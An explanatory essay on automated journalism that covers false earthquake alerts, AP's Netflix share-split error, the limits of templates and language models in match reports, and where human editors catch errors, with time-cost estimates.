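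Instruments can share faults too. On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the USGS's earthquake early warning system, sent phones an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. No earthquake had occurred, whereas the 2017 alert had described a real one. A USGS official thought it was probably the agency's first completely bogus report, according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*.

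ShakeAlert's readings from five stations were weaker confirmation than they seemed, because three of them had the same cause. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes those three to faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth station had a broken seismometer, and the fifth picked up local noise in a town. To use invented percentages, if each station independently gave a false reading 1% of the time, all five would do so together once in ten billion tries. If three of them depended on a link that failed 1% of the time, it would happen once in a million tries, or 10,000 times more often. The same reasoning applies to a newsroom that buys two sports feeds without checking whether both companies copy the scores from the same website.

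### What confirmation costs in time

Confirming a large earthquake near a big city takes almost no effort. The Los Angeles Times later added to its article that Los Angeles would have felt a real earthquake of this kind before the USGS emails arrived. At ABC7, a light flashes in the newsroom during larger earthquakes and a seismograph records the shaking. That afternoon the light stayed off and the needle didn't move, so Sheppard and his colleagues immediately had independent evidence that the report was false. A program could have checked the USGS website for the earthquake in a few seconds. That check would still have relied on the agency, but it would have been enough in this case because the error affected only the emails.

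Small earthquakes are harder to confirm because few people feel them, but a false story about one does less harm. Quakebot could have kept using a single source for most of its stories and required a second only above, say, magnitude 5. This compromise would suit few other subjects. If a company's accounts department types the wrong profit into a press release, every data supplier will repeat the error, and calling the company takes far longer than traders will wait. For amateur football, a publisher could require matching records from both clubs. Easton's record would presumably credit Moreno with his own goal, and the false hat-trick would not appear, but the report would have to wait until both coaches had sent their records.

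Publishers can also simply wait for the first source to correct itself. How long they would have to wait varies enormously.

| False alert | Time until the first sign of the error |
|---|---|
| Yibin, China (August 2026) | 1 to 2 seconds, when the estimate fell sharply |
| Tokyo (2016) | Seconds, when the agency cancelled the alert |
| Santa Barbara (2017) | About 4 minutes to the paper's correction, about an hour to the USGS's second email |
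| Japan (October 2026) | 8 minutes, when the agency cancelled the warning |

The Chinese alert came from the Institute of Care-Life, a disaster-reduction laboratory in Chengdu. Reuters' *Chinese research institute apologises after sparking alarm with 7.7 quake alert* (2026) reports that the institute's estimate was 7.7 five seconds after the earthquake, 6.4 a second later and 3.7 at seven seconds. China's official monitoring centre put the magnitude at 4.7. An early warning system has a good reason to send the first estimate, because people near the epicentre may have only seconds to take cover. That reason doesn't apply to a news story published after the shaking, when it is too late to take cover.

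Waiting is still a weak check. A ten-minute hold would have kept a publisher from running the false Japanese story, but it would also have delayed every true story by ten minutes, and a program that read only USGS emails would still have published the 1925 earthquake. Corrections can also arrive late. In 2016 the Japanese agency's cancellation didn't reach some app operators in time, according to AFP's *False megaquake alert shakes Tokyo*, and users of one app received a warning that the agency had already withdrawn.

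### When the check itself fails

The Japanese agency already had a check that should have prevented the magnitude 9.9 warning. In July 2020, its system placed a magnitude 5.8 earthquake near the remote island of Torishima too close to the mainland and estimated its magnitude at 7.3, partly because it used data from a station more than 800 km away. The agency then decided to exclude stations more than 700 km from the epicentre when calculating magnitudes. *緊急地震速報の過大予測、2020年の再発防止機能が働かず 気象庁が謝罪* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the agency admitted this rule was not working in October 2026. The agency later traced the failure to human error during a system update, according to News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*.

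Nobody seems to have noticed that the rule had stopped working, which is understandable because a check that rarely stops anything looks the same on most days whether it is on or off. A USGS official told iMediaEthics that after the agency's 2017 error, it added a step in which a person confirms such alerts, but people can fall out of the habit of doing that too.

The Japanese agency tested its emergency repair by running the Kamchatka earthquake data through the system again and confirming that it issued no warning. A newsroom's developers can do the same with the Santa Barbara email by keeping it as a test record and running it through the program after every update. They will then find out whether the date check still works before another false alert arrives.

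## Events that the system was not built for

A newsroom can keep a reporter free to cover the next fire without knowing where it will start. In *Making News by Doing Work*, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman (1973) asked how an organisation can have a routine for unexpected events. She spent a little over two years watching journalists at a television station and a morning newspaper in the same American city.

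The journalists told Tuchman that they classified news by subject. She concluded that the way an event happens matters more, because it determines how editors can use their staff. A fire is "spot news", which comes without warning. If the facts take time to emerge, it is also "developing news". A trial or a bill in the legislature is "continuing news", and editors usually know the dates in advance. They can decide a week ahead who will cover the trial and who will be free if there is a fire. The newspaper kept at least three of its 20 general reporters and rewriters in the newsroom from 8 a.m. until midnight. These staff wrote obituaries and short items, partly because the paper needed them and partly to relieve the boredom of waiting.

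Most automated news is about events like the trial. Matches, company results and elections have dates, and editors know roughly what each report will contain. Earthquakes are spot news, but Quakebot can cover them because its developers knew that each one would have a magnitude, a place and a time. Tuchman made a similar point about plane crashes. A crash surprises the newsroom, but journalists already know what to find out, such as where it happened, what failed and how many people died. She wrote of "seemingly" unexpected events because an event that people can recognise as a crash isn't completely unexpected.

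Journalists can change their plans as a story develops. On the night Martin Luther King was assassinated in 1968, a newspaper's executive editor planned a new front page after the first report and another when news agencies described King's condition as grave. When King died, the editor moved every other story below the fold.

Tuchman didn't think journalists always adjusted well. She argued that no set of categories can cover everything, and that people who share the same expectations can all be wrong, as they were about the presidential election between Dewey and Truman. But journalists can revise their categories during an event, while a template system keeps the ones its developers gave it.

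An event can be unexpected in different ways for a program that writes from structured data. Suppose Hale scores ten goals for Northbridge. The record has a field for goals, and only the value is unusual. Or suppose the league starts awarding four points for an away win. The "points" field is still there, but its meaning has changed since last season. If part of the stadium roof falls onto the pitch, the record may have no field for it.

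### Ten goals in one match

The girl who scored ten goals is the easiest of these cases for a program. Software at Klackspark, a Swedish football site, alerted a reporter to her. The site covers six divisions of local men's football and four of women's. Its automated reports are about 100 words long, according to *Automated Content Production*, and its fourteen sports reporters add detail and human interest.

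A check against past values could raise such an alert from the results alone. If the top scorer's goals in these matches have a median of one and an interquartile range of one, ten goals is nine interquartile ranges above the median.

Writing a good story about the ten goals is harder. Under the six rules in the earlier Northbridge example, ten goals would count as a hat-trick, because the hat-trick rule covers three or more. If the winners had also come from two goals down, the report would open with the comeback and mention the "hat-trick" afterwards. Developers can write a rule for ten goals, but only if they think of it beforehand. Philana Patterson, the editor who taught AP's program to write earnings stories, said in Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* (2015) that "you have to think of as many variables as you can," and that even then you might miss some.

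Klackspark didn't need such a rule, because the alert passed the story to a person. That person can phone to find out why a player was recorded as scoring ten goals. The player may be very talented, the other team may have had only seven players, or somebody may have typed 10 instead of 1.

### How a doubled share price became a 71% fall

On 15 July 2015 AP published an automated story about Netflix's second-quarter results. Its headline was "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts", according to Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* Business Insider's *Humans* quotes a sentence from the story stating that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the beginning of the year. In fact, the shares had more than doubled and the profit had beaten the forecasts.

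The cause was a share split. Netflix (2015) had announced on 23 June that shareholders would receive six additional shares for each one they owned. Trading at the new price began on 15 July, the same day as the earnings report. The split itself didn't make shareholders richer or poorer, because they had seven times as many shares, each worth a seventh as much. Business Insider put the price at around $700 on Tuesday and $98 on Wednesday, when seven shares were worth $686.

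The automated story compared figures for new shares with figures for old ones.

| Measure | Comparison in the story | Comparison in new shares |
|---|---|---|
| Share price since January | $338 to $98, a fall of 71% | $48 to $98, a rise of 103% |
| Profit per share against forecast | 6 cents against 32, a miss | 6 cents against 4.6, a beat |

The January prices in the table follow from the other figures. If $98 was 29% of the January price, that price was about $338, or about $48 when divided by seven.

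Fortune (2015) did the profit calculation in the other direction, converting new shares to old. Six cents for each new share equals 42 cents for each old one, which beat a forecast of 28 cents. AP's forecast of 32 cents probably came from a different group of analysts, and Netflix beat that too. Adjusted for the split, however, profit per share had fallen from 16 cents to 6 over the year. A gloomy story about Netflix's earnings was therefore plausible at first glance, and an editor who remembered the year-earlier figure might have believed the headline.

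### Bad data or a missing rule

Accounts differ on who or what was to blame for the error. Business Insider blamed the "robot", and *Automated Content Production* attributes the error to an algorithm that didn't account for stock splits. Lou Ferrara, an AP vice president, told Splinter on the day that AP didn't yet know the source of the error. Two months later, Nieman Reports explained that the data sent to the program didn't reflect the split. Patterson thought it wrong to blame automation because, she said, bad data produces a bad story.

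The later explanation is the most convincing, because AP had had time to investigate and the figures fit. The profit of 6 cents was per new share and the forecast of 32 cents per old one, so the program must have received a mixture. AP corrected the automated story, but a surviving AP correction from that week, Michael Liedtke's *Correction*, concerns a separate article by a reporter, which had put the split a week too early. The reporter's mistake had much less effect.

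"Bad data" is still only part of the explanation. The 32-cent forecast and the January price were both real, but one was based on shares before the split and the other on shares after it. The supplier should have converted the old figures. The program's designers could also have required a label on each figure showing whether it referred to old or new shares, or added a check for splits.

One such check uses only figures from that day's news. Netflix made a profit of $26.3 million, or 6 cents a share, which implies about 438 million shares. Before the split there were about 63 million. A program that did this division every quarter could have held the story when the number of shares jumped sevenfold.

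Nieman Reports found that the program had no automatic warning for a fall as large as 71%. AP had checks for wild anomalies by the time Diakopoulos wrote about them, and he gave a 90% drop in share price as an example. If 90% was the actual limit, the Netflix story would still have passed, because the apparent fall was 71% since January and 86% overnight.

The disagreement over blame also makes AP's error count harder to interpret. Patterson told Nieman Reports that the algorithm had caused only two published errors since the project began. If AP attributed the Netflix error to data, it presumably wasn't one of the two. The low count is therefore weak evidence of how often the stories were wrong. AP's claim that automation had lowered the overall error rate is also hard to check, because Patterson declined to give exact figures.

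AP and its supplier seem to handle splits better now. Netflix split its shares again in November 2025, ten for one. The automated story on its next results, Associated Press' *Netflix* (2026), gave the analysts' forecast as 55 cents per new share, equivalent to $5.50 per old share. The automated story from July (Associated Press, 2026) also used matching figures, a profit of 80 cents against a forecast of 79. But this was an easier test than the one in 2015, because the supplier had about two months to convert its figures before the January results.

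### A change in tax law

Changes in US tax law can cause a similar problem, because a new tax rate can turn a good quarter into a reported loss. AP's editors have had to decide whether to switch off automation because of one such change.

In December 2017, Congress cut the main tax rate on company profits from 35% to 21%. A hypothetical company with $1 billion of past losses to deduct from future taxable profits would save $350 million in tax at the old rate, but only $210 million at the new one. Accounting rules would require the company to record the $140 million difference as a cost immediately.

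Suppose the company has 100 million shares and would have earned $100 million, but a $140 million tax charge leaves it with a loss of $40 million, or 40 cents a share. Suppose also that analysts had forecast a profit of 95 cents a share, leaving out one-off items as they often do. A template would generate a story saying the company missed forecasts by $1.35 a share. But without the tax charge, the company earned $1 a share, slightly more than analysts expected, and it will pay a lower tax rate in future.

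A company that had put money aside for future tax bills would show the opposite effect, a large one-off gain. No single correction works for both cases, and a program can't choose the right one unless the data separate the tax effect from the rest of the profit.

If AP left the automation on, it would publish stories with correct figures and misleading conclusions. Switching it off would prevent these stories, but AP would also lose its coverage of thousands of smaller companies that no reporter has time to write about. Editors could take a few minutes to add a sentence to every template explaining that the new law might have distorted the results, but readers still wouldn't know how the law had affected a particular company.

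People who follow business news expected both the tax law and the share split. Netflix announced its split 22 days before trading began at the new price. Changes in what the data mean are often public in advance, so an editor who keeps a calendar of them can prepare for many.

A field can also mean different things in different places, as with the Swiss death counts. In 2013, the investigative newsroom ProPublica used software from Narrative Science to write profiles of 52,000 American schools, comparing each school with another. Its editors knew from their reporting that economic and policy conditions vary widely across the country, so they limited the comparisons to schools in the same district or state. Kris Hammond of Narrative Science told Nieman Reports that other comparisons would have made "false analogies", even though the data looked the same.

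### When the stadium roof collapses

Diakopoulos's example of an event beyond a program's design is "stadium rafters collapsing on a soccer match". The collapse would make the match far more newsworthy, but the program may have no way to represent it because it isn't part of the game.

Suppose part of the roof falls at Northbridge's ground an hour into the invented match against Easton. Easton leads 2–1, after its two early goals and Hale's first for Northbridge. If the match record has a status field and somebody enters "abandoned", the program can stop. If there is no such field, the program may treat the last score as final and report that Easton won 2–1 away from home, without mentioning the roof.

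A collapse ten minutes after the final whistle would be even harder to detect. The record would show a 3–2 win for Northbridge, with every field filled in and every value correct, just as it would after an ordinary match. A program that receives only the record must treat both matches the same way, however many checks its developers have written.

The Norwegian News Agency worried a lot about how its football program should handle exceptional matches and chose to publish no automated stories about them, according to *Automated Content Production*. This makes sense, because a missing report does less harm than a cheerful one about a match where people have died. But it means a journalist has to write the stories about the matches that most people want to read about.

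The rule is easy to state, but somebody has to recognise the exception. Diakopoulos concludes that this requires human oversight, because an automated system cannot detect gaps in its own data. The two identical records support his conclusion for programs with a single data feed, because the decision to stop the story has to be based on information from outside that feed.

Developers could try to supply that information by adding a "serious incident" field, but a person at the ground would have to fill it in, probably while helping people out of the stand. The program would then be relying on that person's judgement. Alternatively, the program could search news sites for the names of the two clubs before publishing. This would probably work within minutes in a top division, but for a match with 412 spectators, the automated report may be the only coverage, and it may appear before anybody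 has written about the roof.

Many exceptional matches involve no accident. The crowd may have come to honour a player who died that week. The journalists in Thurman's workshops gave the example of a club's last match at its old ground, which would not appear on a list of dangerous incidents. Developers can keep adding fields and rules as they learn of new cases, but Lisa Gibbs of AP told Diakopoulos that greater sophistication also increases the chance of error.

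### What a language model can do without a field

A language model can report a collapsed roof without having a field for it. If a text commentary mentions the collapse, a good model will almost certainly put it at the top of the report, even if nobody who set up the system had anticipated such an event. This advantage over templates depends on the event being in the source material and on the model giving it enough weight.

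In September 2024, the American sports broadcaster ESPN began publishing AI-written match reports on women's football and lacrosse, which it described as underserved sports that had no match reports on its site. The AI wrote the reports from "event data and/or transcripts", and ESPN promised that a human editor would review each one.

On the first weekend, the San Diego Wave lost 4–1 to the North Carolina Courage. It was the last match for Alex Morgan, who had won two World Cups with the United States. She captained the Wave, took a penalty, and left the field in tears after 13 minutes. ESPN's 215-word report didn't mention her, as Awful Announcing (2024) pointed out. The report named her teammate Kennedy Wesley as the standout player. An AP report, which ABC News published as *Alex Morgan says goodbye in San Diego to crowd of 26,500*, opened with the farewell.

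Awful Announcing accepted that everything in ESPN's AI report might be accurate. ESPN had published a separate article about Morgan, although the link to it was easy to miss. But ESPN added her to the AI report about twelve hours after publication, so someone there evidently agreed she belonged in it.

ESPN's description of its method leaves two possible explanations for the omission. If the model received only event data, the record would have shown a captain leaving the field early, which usually means an injury, and nothing to indicate a farewell. If the model also received a transcript of the broadcast, the commentators must have talked about Morgan, and the model gave that too little weight. The first problem calls for better source material, and the second for better instructions or a better model. The report also left out the penalty, which match data normally include, and this slightly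 favours the second explanation.

The model could not have learned about the farewell in training, because Morgan had announced her retirement only three days earlier. A web search for the two teams would have found it immediately, and a person who followed the sport would have known about it. ESPN's process included an editor, but Awful Announcing couldn't tell whether the editor had missed the omission or considered it unimportant.

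In October 2025, Major League Soccer's website carried AI-generated match reports with a notice that they came from match data and that editorial staff had not reviewed them, according to Front Office Sports' *MLS Publishes Unchecked AI-Generated Game Recaps* (2025). The article described the reports as heavy with statistics but didn't identify any false statement in them. If a famous player had said goodbye in one of those matches, the match data probably wouldn't have shown it, and nobody would have had a chance to add it before publication.

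### AI assistants and breaking news

A language model's training data ends at a certain date, so a model without a search tool may still identify someone who resigned the next day as prime minister. ChatGPT couldn't search the web when OpenAI released it in 2022. Today's leading assistants can, so they can at least answer questions about this week's events.

Chatbots that can search the web still give unreliable answers about the news. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31% of answers, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, including outdated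 information. For example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after he had died.

The 45% includes accurate answers with poor or missing sources, and the assistants had to find their own material, so it is not an error rate for automated news stories. Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The judges worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for the public's attention, though they were also well placed to know the stories. The study tested versions from mid-2025, and current ones are probably better. The BBC had already found some improvement since its own earlier test.

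The pope error is a simple case because thousands of pages had the right answer by then. During a breaking story, the pages contradict each other. Tuchman's example of developing news was a plane crash at 2 p.m. that damages two houses and kills eight people. Suppose a reader asks an assistant about the crash at 3.15 p.m., and its search finds the following pages, invented for this example.

| Page | Time shown | Deaths reported |
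|---|---|---|
| News agency | 2.20 p.m. | At least 2 |
| Three sites repeating the agency | 2.25 to 2.40 p.m. | At least 2 |
| Fire service | 3.05 p.m. | 8 |
| Website that republished the agency's first report | 3.12 p.m. | At least 2 |

Five of the six pages give a figure of at least two, so an assistant that follows the majority will give an outdated number. One that relies on the newest page will make the same mistake, because the last site put a new time on an old report. The best answer is eight, from the fire service, but to choose it the assistant has to work out who could know the number and which pages copied from others. If the search index doesn't yet include the fire service's page, the assistant will give the wrong answer however well it chooses among the available pages.

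A journalist on the story has the same difficulty but knows that early numbers change. Tuchman's newspaper treated such a story as unfinished, and editors replaced each version as more facts arrived. A publisher can do the same with an automated article by running the search again and updating the text. Without an update, the page still reads "at least two people have died", which matches what the agency reported at 2.20 but may be out of date.

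Live search helps most with events that many people have already written about, such as Morgan's retirement, a new pope or a share split announced three weeks earlier. In the first minutes of an event, or with local news, there may be nothing to find. If the roof falls at Northbridge and the program's match report is the first web page about that afternoon, the next assistant to search for the match will find a report of a 3–2 win that doesn't mention the roof.

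## Where people step in

If the stadium roof collapses at Northbridge, somebody has to notice before the program publishes a routine match report. That could be a reporter who phones the coach for a quotation, an editor who reads the draft, or a developer who can switch the program off. People who choose the data and write the rules influence thousands of stories, but they work before any of them exist. An editor who approves a story sees the finished text, but only one story at a time and often without the data behind it.

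### Choosing the data and the task

A person choosing data sees tables and documentation. They can pick another source, ask for an extra field or decide that a program shouldn't write the story at all. This stage is the best time to catch incomplete data or a count that readers will misunderstand.

It helps to decide on the story before looking for data. Danzon-Chambaud and Cornia (2024), in *The cultural capital you need to work with automated news*, interviewed staff at 23 news organisations. A BBC editor told them that their team worked out what a person would want to write, then looked for the data to fill it. A team that starts with a table of free intensive care beds may never think about nurses, but a team that starts by asking whether hospitals can take more patients will notice that the table has no staff column.

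Newsrooms also have to revisit their choice of data sources. Tamedia took its COVID-19 figures from the Swiss cantons because the federal government couldn't reliably supply them in machine-readable form. Tamedia's project lead told CJR that journalists had to keep rethinking and updating their sources.

With language models, editors choose the task as well as the data. Fjell-Ljom, a small Norwegian local paper, has tried them on hundreds of stories since January 2026. Vold (2026), in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, explains that the editors now decide which sources the model gets and where a mistake would be serious enough to need a person. They prefer fixed rules to generative AI when rules can do the job. They run the model on their own computer, so a supplier can't update it without warning, but local models are sometimes weaker.

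### Writing and testing the rules

The people who write the rules see the templates and some sample stories. They can change any sentence or threshold and catch any unusual case they anticipate.

A journalist at Tamedia gave Danzon-Chambaud and Cornia the example of Swiss referendums, some of which need a majority of cantons as well as a majority of voters. A template that checks only the popular vote would report that a proposal with 52% had passed, even if most cantons had rejected it. Testing the template on a few past referendums probably wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the two majorities usually agree, so somebody has to invent a test record in which they differ.

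Subject experts are good at supplying such cases. Before the British general election of December 2019, BBC News Labs, which tries out new technology for the broadcaster, went through dozens of them with the BBC's political research unit. According to CJR's *The Tow Center newsletter* (2022), the cases included candidates who had changed party and seats where legal proceedings were under way. The Washington Post's political journalists did the same for American races that go to a runoff or have no winner on election night.

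Experts also catch misleading words. The Belgian publisher Sudpresse rejected its software supplier's suggestion to describe a football team that lost 0–5 as "crushed". An executive told Danzon-Chambaud and Cornia that in Belgium 0–5 can also be the score when a team forfeits, so the description could be false even when the score was correct. A developer who didn't know Belgian football would have had no reason to suspect this.

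Sports editors tried out at least 70 or 80 versions of the Norwegian News Agency's football program before its launch, according to *Automated Content Production*. Even careful editing of samples has limits. ProPublica's Scott Klein found that editing one of its 52,000 school profiles didn't mean he had edited them all, because a change that suits one school may not suit another.

With a language model, people edit instructions instead of rules. When Fjell-Ljom's editors asked a model to summarise meeting minutes that contained no quotations, the summary several times included some. Nobody had said those words, though the content was not exactly wrong. Vold reports, without giving figures, that adding a step in which the model checks the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem. An ordinary program could do part of this check more dependably by searching the source for each quotation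 and holding the draft if it found no exact match. Given a transcript of Poilievre's speech, such a program would have stopped the "turncoats" quotation.

Fjell-Ljom doesn't yet have a fixed set of tests to run whenever the model or the instructions change, though it plans to build one. Until then, its editors can't easily tell whether correcting one fault has caused another.

### Entering doubtful values by hand

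Several newsrooms responded to the unreliable COVID-19 data by having people enter the numbers. At Canadian Press, reporters across the country typed their own province's or territory's figures into a shared spreadsheet, which spread the work across time zones. A script turned the figures into stories and charts whenever a journalist requested them on a web page. Each reporter saw the official figures with their original headings and notes. A reporter who sees these can find a number that has moved and may notice a changed label.

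People make typing errors when they enter data by hand. Some of these errors stopped the calculations, but 130 typed instead of 310 would have gone straight into the story. The developer told CJR that people don't read the instructions for a tool that looks simple.

Helsingin Sanomat used people only where it needed them. In the mornings, its program took figures from a structured feed and sent short texts to reporters on the messaging service Slack, who could publish them unchanged or edit them. In the afternoons, the figures came in the web table whose columns kept moving, so the program only checked for an update and sent an alert. Somebody then copied the numbers into a spreadsheet, which the program could use to write a text. This division of labour seems sensible, because a program can keep checking a page for changes and a person can still find the hospital figures when they are in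 a different column.

The Times had a similar alert for figures that arrived at unpredictable times. Public Health England usually published them in the late afternoon or early evening, but they could arrive as late as 10 p.m. When the date in the database was that day's, the paper's program told journalists they could generate the new text. The alert saved them from refreshing the page all evening and from mistaking the previous day's figures for new ones. Neither paper's method would have corrected a false number that the health authority had published.

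### Exceptions, fallbacks and gaps

When figures look wrong, a newsroom needs something to publish while it finds out why. Bayerischer Rundfunk's COVID-19 newsletter fell back on the previous day's figures, with a warning that they were out of date. CJR doesn't specify whether a person or a program judged that the new figures looked wrong. If an error did reach the newsletter, the team fixed it and issued a correction. Falling back on the previous day's figures suits running totals but not football, because a match has no result from the day before.

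Reuters has double and triple redundancy in its systems for financial news, where speed matters most, and in some cases a person as a fallback, according to *Automated Content Production*. The book doesn't describe the arrangement in detail. Duplicate systems generally protect against a crash or fault in one of them, but they don't help if the press release they all read contains a wrong figure. A person who takes over could question the figure, but would work more slowly.

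The BBC decided in advance which election results needed extra attention. On election night, journalists received a Slack message for each result, with a link to the automated draft. For some constituencies, such as those of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the speaker of the House of Commons, the message included extra information. A list like this helps people focus on the stories where a mistake would matter most, but it doesn't help them spot a surprise in a seat that isn't on it.

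A template can also include a deliberate gap for a reporter to fill. *Automated Content Production* suggests that a football template could contain a marker for a quotation from the coach. The program would send a reporter a request and wait for the answer before publishing. In a looser version of this, AP reporters already conduct interviews to add quotations to some automated earnings stories.

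Phoning a coach for a quotation may be more useful as a check on the story than for the quotation itself. If a reporter rings Northbridge's coach after the roof has fallen, the coach will mention it immediately, even if the match record doesn't. Most other checks use the same data as the story, but the coach was there. The Norwegian News Agency decided not to automate reports of exceptional football matches, and a call before each report would make that decision much easier to carry out. For amateur football, though, the call could easily take more time than the story justifies.

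The BBC has tried collecting quotations before the figures arrive. For nearly 7,000 local stories about shopping streets, a journalist asked a business representative for two comments, one for streets that were doing well and one for streets in decline, and the program inserted whichever fitted. A BBC technologist, discussing the same idea for hospital waiting times, told Danzon-Chambaud and Cornia that it was awkward to quote people on something they had only responded to hypothetically. The journalist thought it was fair if the interviewee understood the plan. With this method, nobody speaks to a source afterwards, so the quotation no longer works as a check.

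### Approving individual items

An editor who must approve a story can reword, hold or reject it. The editor can catch clumsy sentences, bad emphasis and, with the source at hand, false statements.

*Election results lessons from a real world NLG system* (Reiter, 2019) reports that the BBC insisted that a person check and edit every computer-generated article before publication, close to 700 of them for the 2019 election. One of the checkers, a software engineer with a background in journalism, changed headlines that said the winner had more than 50% of the vote when the share was over 75%. The headlines were accurate, so a test for false values would not have caught them, but she worried that readers would take the understatement as political bias.

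At The Times, journalists copied the automated text into the publishing system after an editorial check, and by then the numbers could be out of date. The data team eventually got permission to republish a story without another check if only the numbers had changed. If the opening changed, for instance because the centre of the pandemic had moved from China to Europe, an editor had to check the story again. This was a reasonable compromise, because editors had already approved the other sentences. But a wrong hospital figure in the fifth paragraph wouldn't change the opening, so it could be published without an editor seeing it unless a check on the incoming data caught it.

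At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a language model proposes a headline, search terms and other details for each of the roughly 200 new articles a day. Another model checks each proposal before a journalist reviews it, followed by an editor, depending on how the newsroom works. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, reports that in October the checking model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. He discloses that VG's owner, Schibsted Media, helps fund his research centre.

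The order makes sense because journalists' time is scarcer than the model's. The rejection rate measures how often one model objected to another's work, but not how often the objection was right or how many poor headlines got through. Journalists see only the proposals that passed, so they may think the first model is more reliable than it is.

Bergens Tidende, a regional daily with the same owner, doesn't currently let AI write its reporters' stories, but a model writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter checks it first, then an editor. The paper's development editor guessed that one in ten of these versions needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it misses what the reporter thinks is the main point. The reporter has just written the article and so is the best person to catch an omission, which an editor who reads only the short version may not notice.

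### Adding local context

In Britain, the agency RADAR supplies local papers with many automated stories. Its journalists write one template and fill it with each area's figures. For *Automated Journalism in UK Local Newsrooms*, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Barling (2023) conducted interviews between September 2021 and March 2022 with two RADAR employees and nine journalists and editors who used the service.

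Most of the local journalists treated a RADAR story as a starting point. They removed some of the numbers, explained unfamiliar terms and asked local officials for comment. They also looked for people whose experience could illustrate the figures. One journalist described opening with a woman's picture and her story, then using the statistics to back it up. An editor thought readers would be "a little underwhelmed" by the stories if they ran unedited.

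Checking an automated story with sources can expose problems that a proofreader would miss. Suppose a template produces a story saying that burglaries in a town have doubled. A reporter might have to ask a local police officer to learn that the force has changed how it records them.

The journalists were less inclined to check the data. Some occasionally looked at the sources, but most of them trusted figures from the government and an agency with links to the Press Association, Britain's national news agency. One called RADAR's process "a bit of a black box". Not every story got extra reporting, either. An editor said that many of the company's newsrooms used the copy unchanged, and another admitted that in a quiet week they might pursue a story they would otherwise have ignored. The attention a story received probably depended on how busy the newsroom was as well as how risky the story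 was. The sample was eleven people chosen because they knew the service, so it can't show how common each practice is.

### Watching the stream

People who watch a stream of stories can look for patterns that an editor reading one draft can't see. *Automated Content Production* reports that one template at RADAR could produce 250 local versions of a story, and that people checked about one story in ten.

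Suppose an editor reads 25 of the 250 stories, chosen at random. If a bad rule affects every story, the first one they read will contain the error. If bad data affect only five towns, each faulty story has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all five are left out is about 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the editor has only a 41% chance of reading a faulty story. With one faulty town, that chance drops to 10%. Random samples are therefore better at catching bad rules than bad data in a few towns. Editors could improve their chances by always including the towns with the highest, lowest and missing values.

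Stories that change with the reader's location need another kind of monitoring. During the 2016 American election, Washington Post staff used software that made their computers appear to be elsewhere to check whether the articles adapted correctly.

People can't find the stories a program failed to write by checking its output. Quakebot once missed a noticeable earthquake in the Pacific because its rules covered too small an area. The Los Angeles Times extended the boundary further out to sea, but somebody first had to learn of the earthquake another way.

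Some of the most useful oversight is tracking changes at companies rather than checking stories. Editors on AP's breaking news desk note when companies move their headquarters or split their shares, as Netflix did, and update the system.

### Stopping and correcting

When a program goes wrong, it keeps publishing until somebody switches it off. That person has usually seen a few odd stories or a complaint, and may not yet know the cause. Switching it off works well against a fault that repeats, such as a moved data column or a bad rule, but does little about a language model's one-off errors. It also blocks correct stories and leaves the false ones online.

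The person who spots the fault also needs the power to act. If a sports editor sees a placeholder in the evening's first match report but only the software company can stop the program, the rest of the reports will go out as well.

Corrections address errors that readers have already seen. In an earlier Quakebot error, the USGS announced ten minutes after its alert that the earthquake was a false reading caused by aftershocks in Japan. The Los Angeles Times updated the post and wrote another story explaining how such false readings happen.

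In a large stream of automated stories, the hard part of making corrections is finding every affected story. RADAR kept a record of all the COVID-19 numbers it used, because public bodies sometimes changed theirs later. Its editor told CJR that the agency had to be able to defend having reported a story. If a newsroom also records which stories used each number, it can find all of those stories when the number changes. This record won't help find invented quotations, so somebody has to read the stories to catch them.

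### The earliest chance to catch each failure

An editor could still catch most of these failures later, but after more work or more false stories. The last column lists what the person would need in order to notice them.

| Failure | Earliest point | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources count deaths differently | Choosing the data | Both definitions |
| The rules omit a rare referendum result | Testing the rules | An invented test record |
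| A share split changes what a figure means | Updating the system before results day | The company's announcement |
| Hospital figures move to another column | Entering the values | The original web page |
| The record credits a goal to the wrong player | Confirming the values | A witness or a second record |
| An old earthquake arrives as a new one | Handling a flagged exception | A date check and the USGS website |
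| The roof falls after the final whistle | Phoning for a quotation | Somebody at the ground |
| A language model invents a quotation | Approving the item | The recording or transcript |
| A summary leaves out the main point | Approving the item | Knowledge of the full article |
| The program misses an event entirely | Watching the stream | News from outside the program |
| An agency revises a figure after publication | Correcting | A record of which stories used it |

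## How well human checking works and what it costs

Automated writing saves time only if checking the text is quicker than writing it by hand. Newsrooms rarely measure this. When Trattner asked three Norwegian news organisations in 2026 what their checks cost, none had a measured figure. Bergens Tidende's development editor gave the most useful answer, with these estimates for the paper's AI-written short versions of stories.

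| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| The reporter who wrote the story checks the short version | A few seconds to about two minutes |
| An editor checks it too | Another minute or two |
| The reporter writes a short version by hand | Three to five minutes |

These figures, and his guess that one short version in ten needs a fix, are enough for a rough calculation. Bergens Tidende, like its owner, helps fund Trattner's research centre, so its editor has some reason to speak well of the system, but the savings he describes are modest.

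### When checking saves time

Let c be the total checking time, p the chance that a text needs a fix, f the time a fix takes and w the time it takes to write the text by hand. The program saves time if

c + p × f < w

At the middle of each range, the reporter takes 1 minute and the editor 1.5, so c is 2.5, while writing by hand takes 4. The estimates don't include how long a fix takes, so we assume 2 minutes. The left side is then 2.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.7 minutes, which saves 1.3 minutes per story. Bergens Tidende's reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, so the whole paper would save about 20 to 26 minutes a day.

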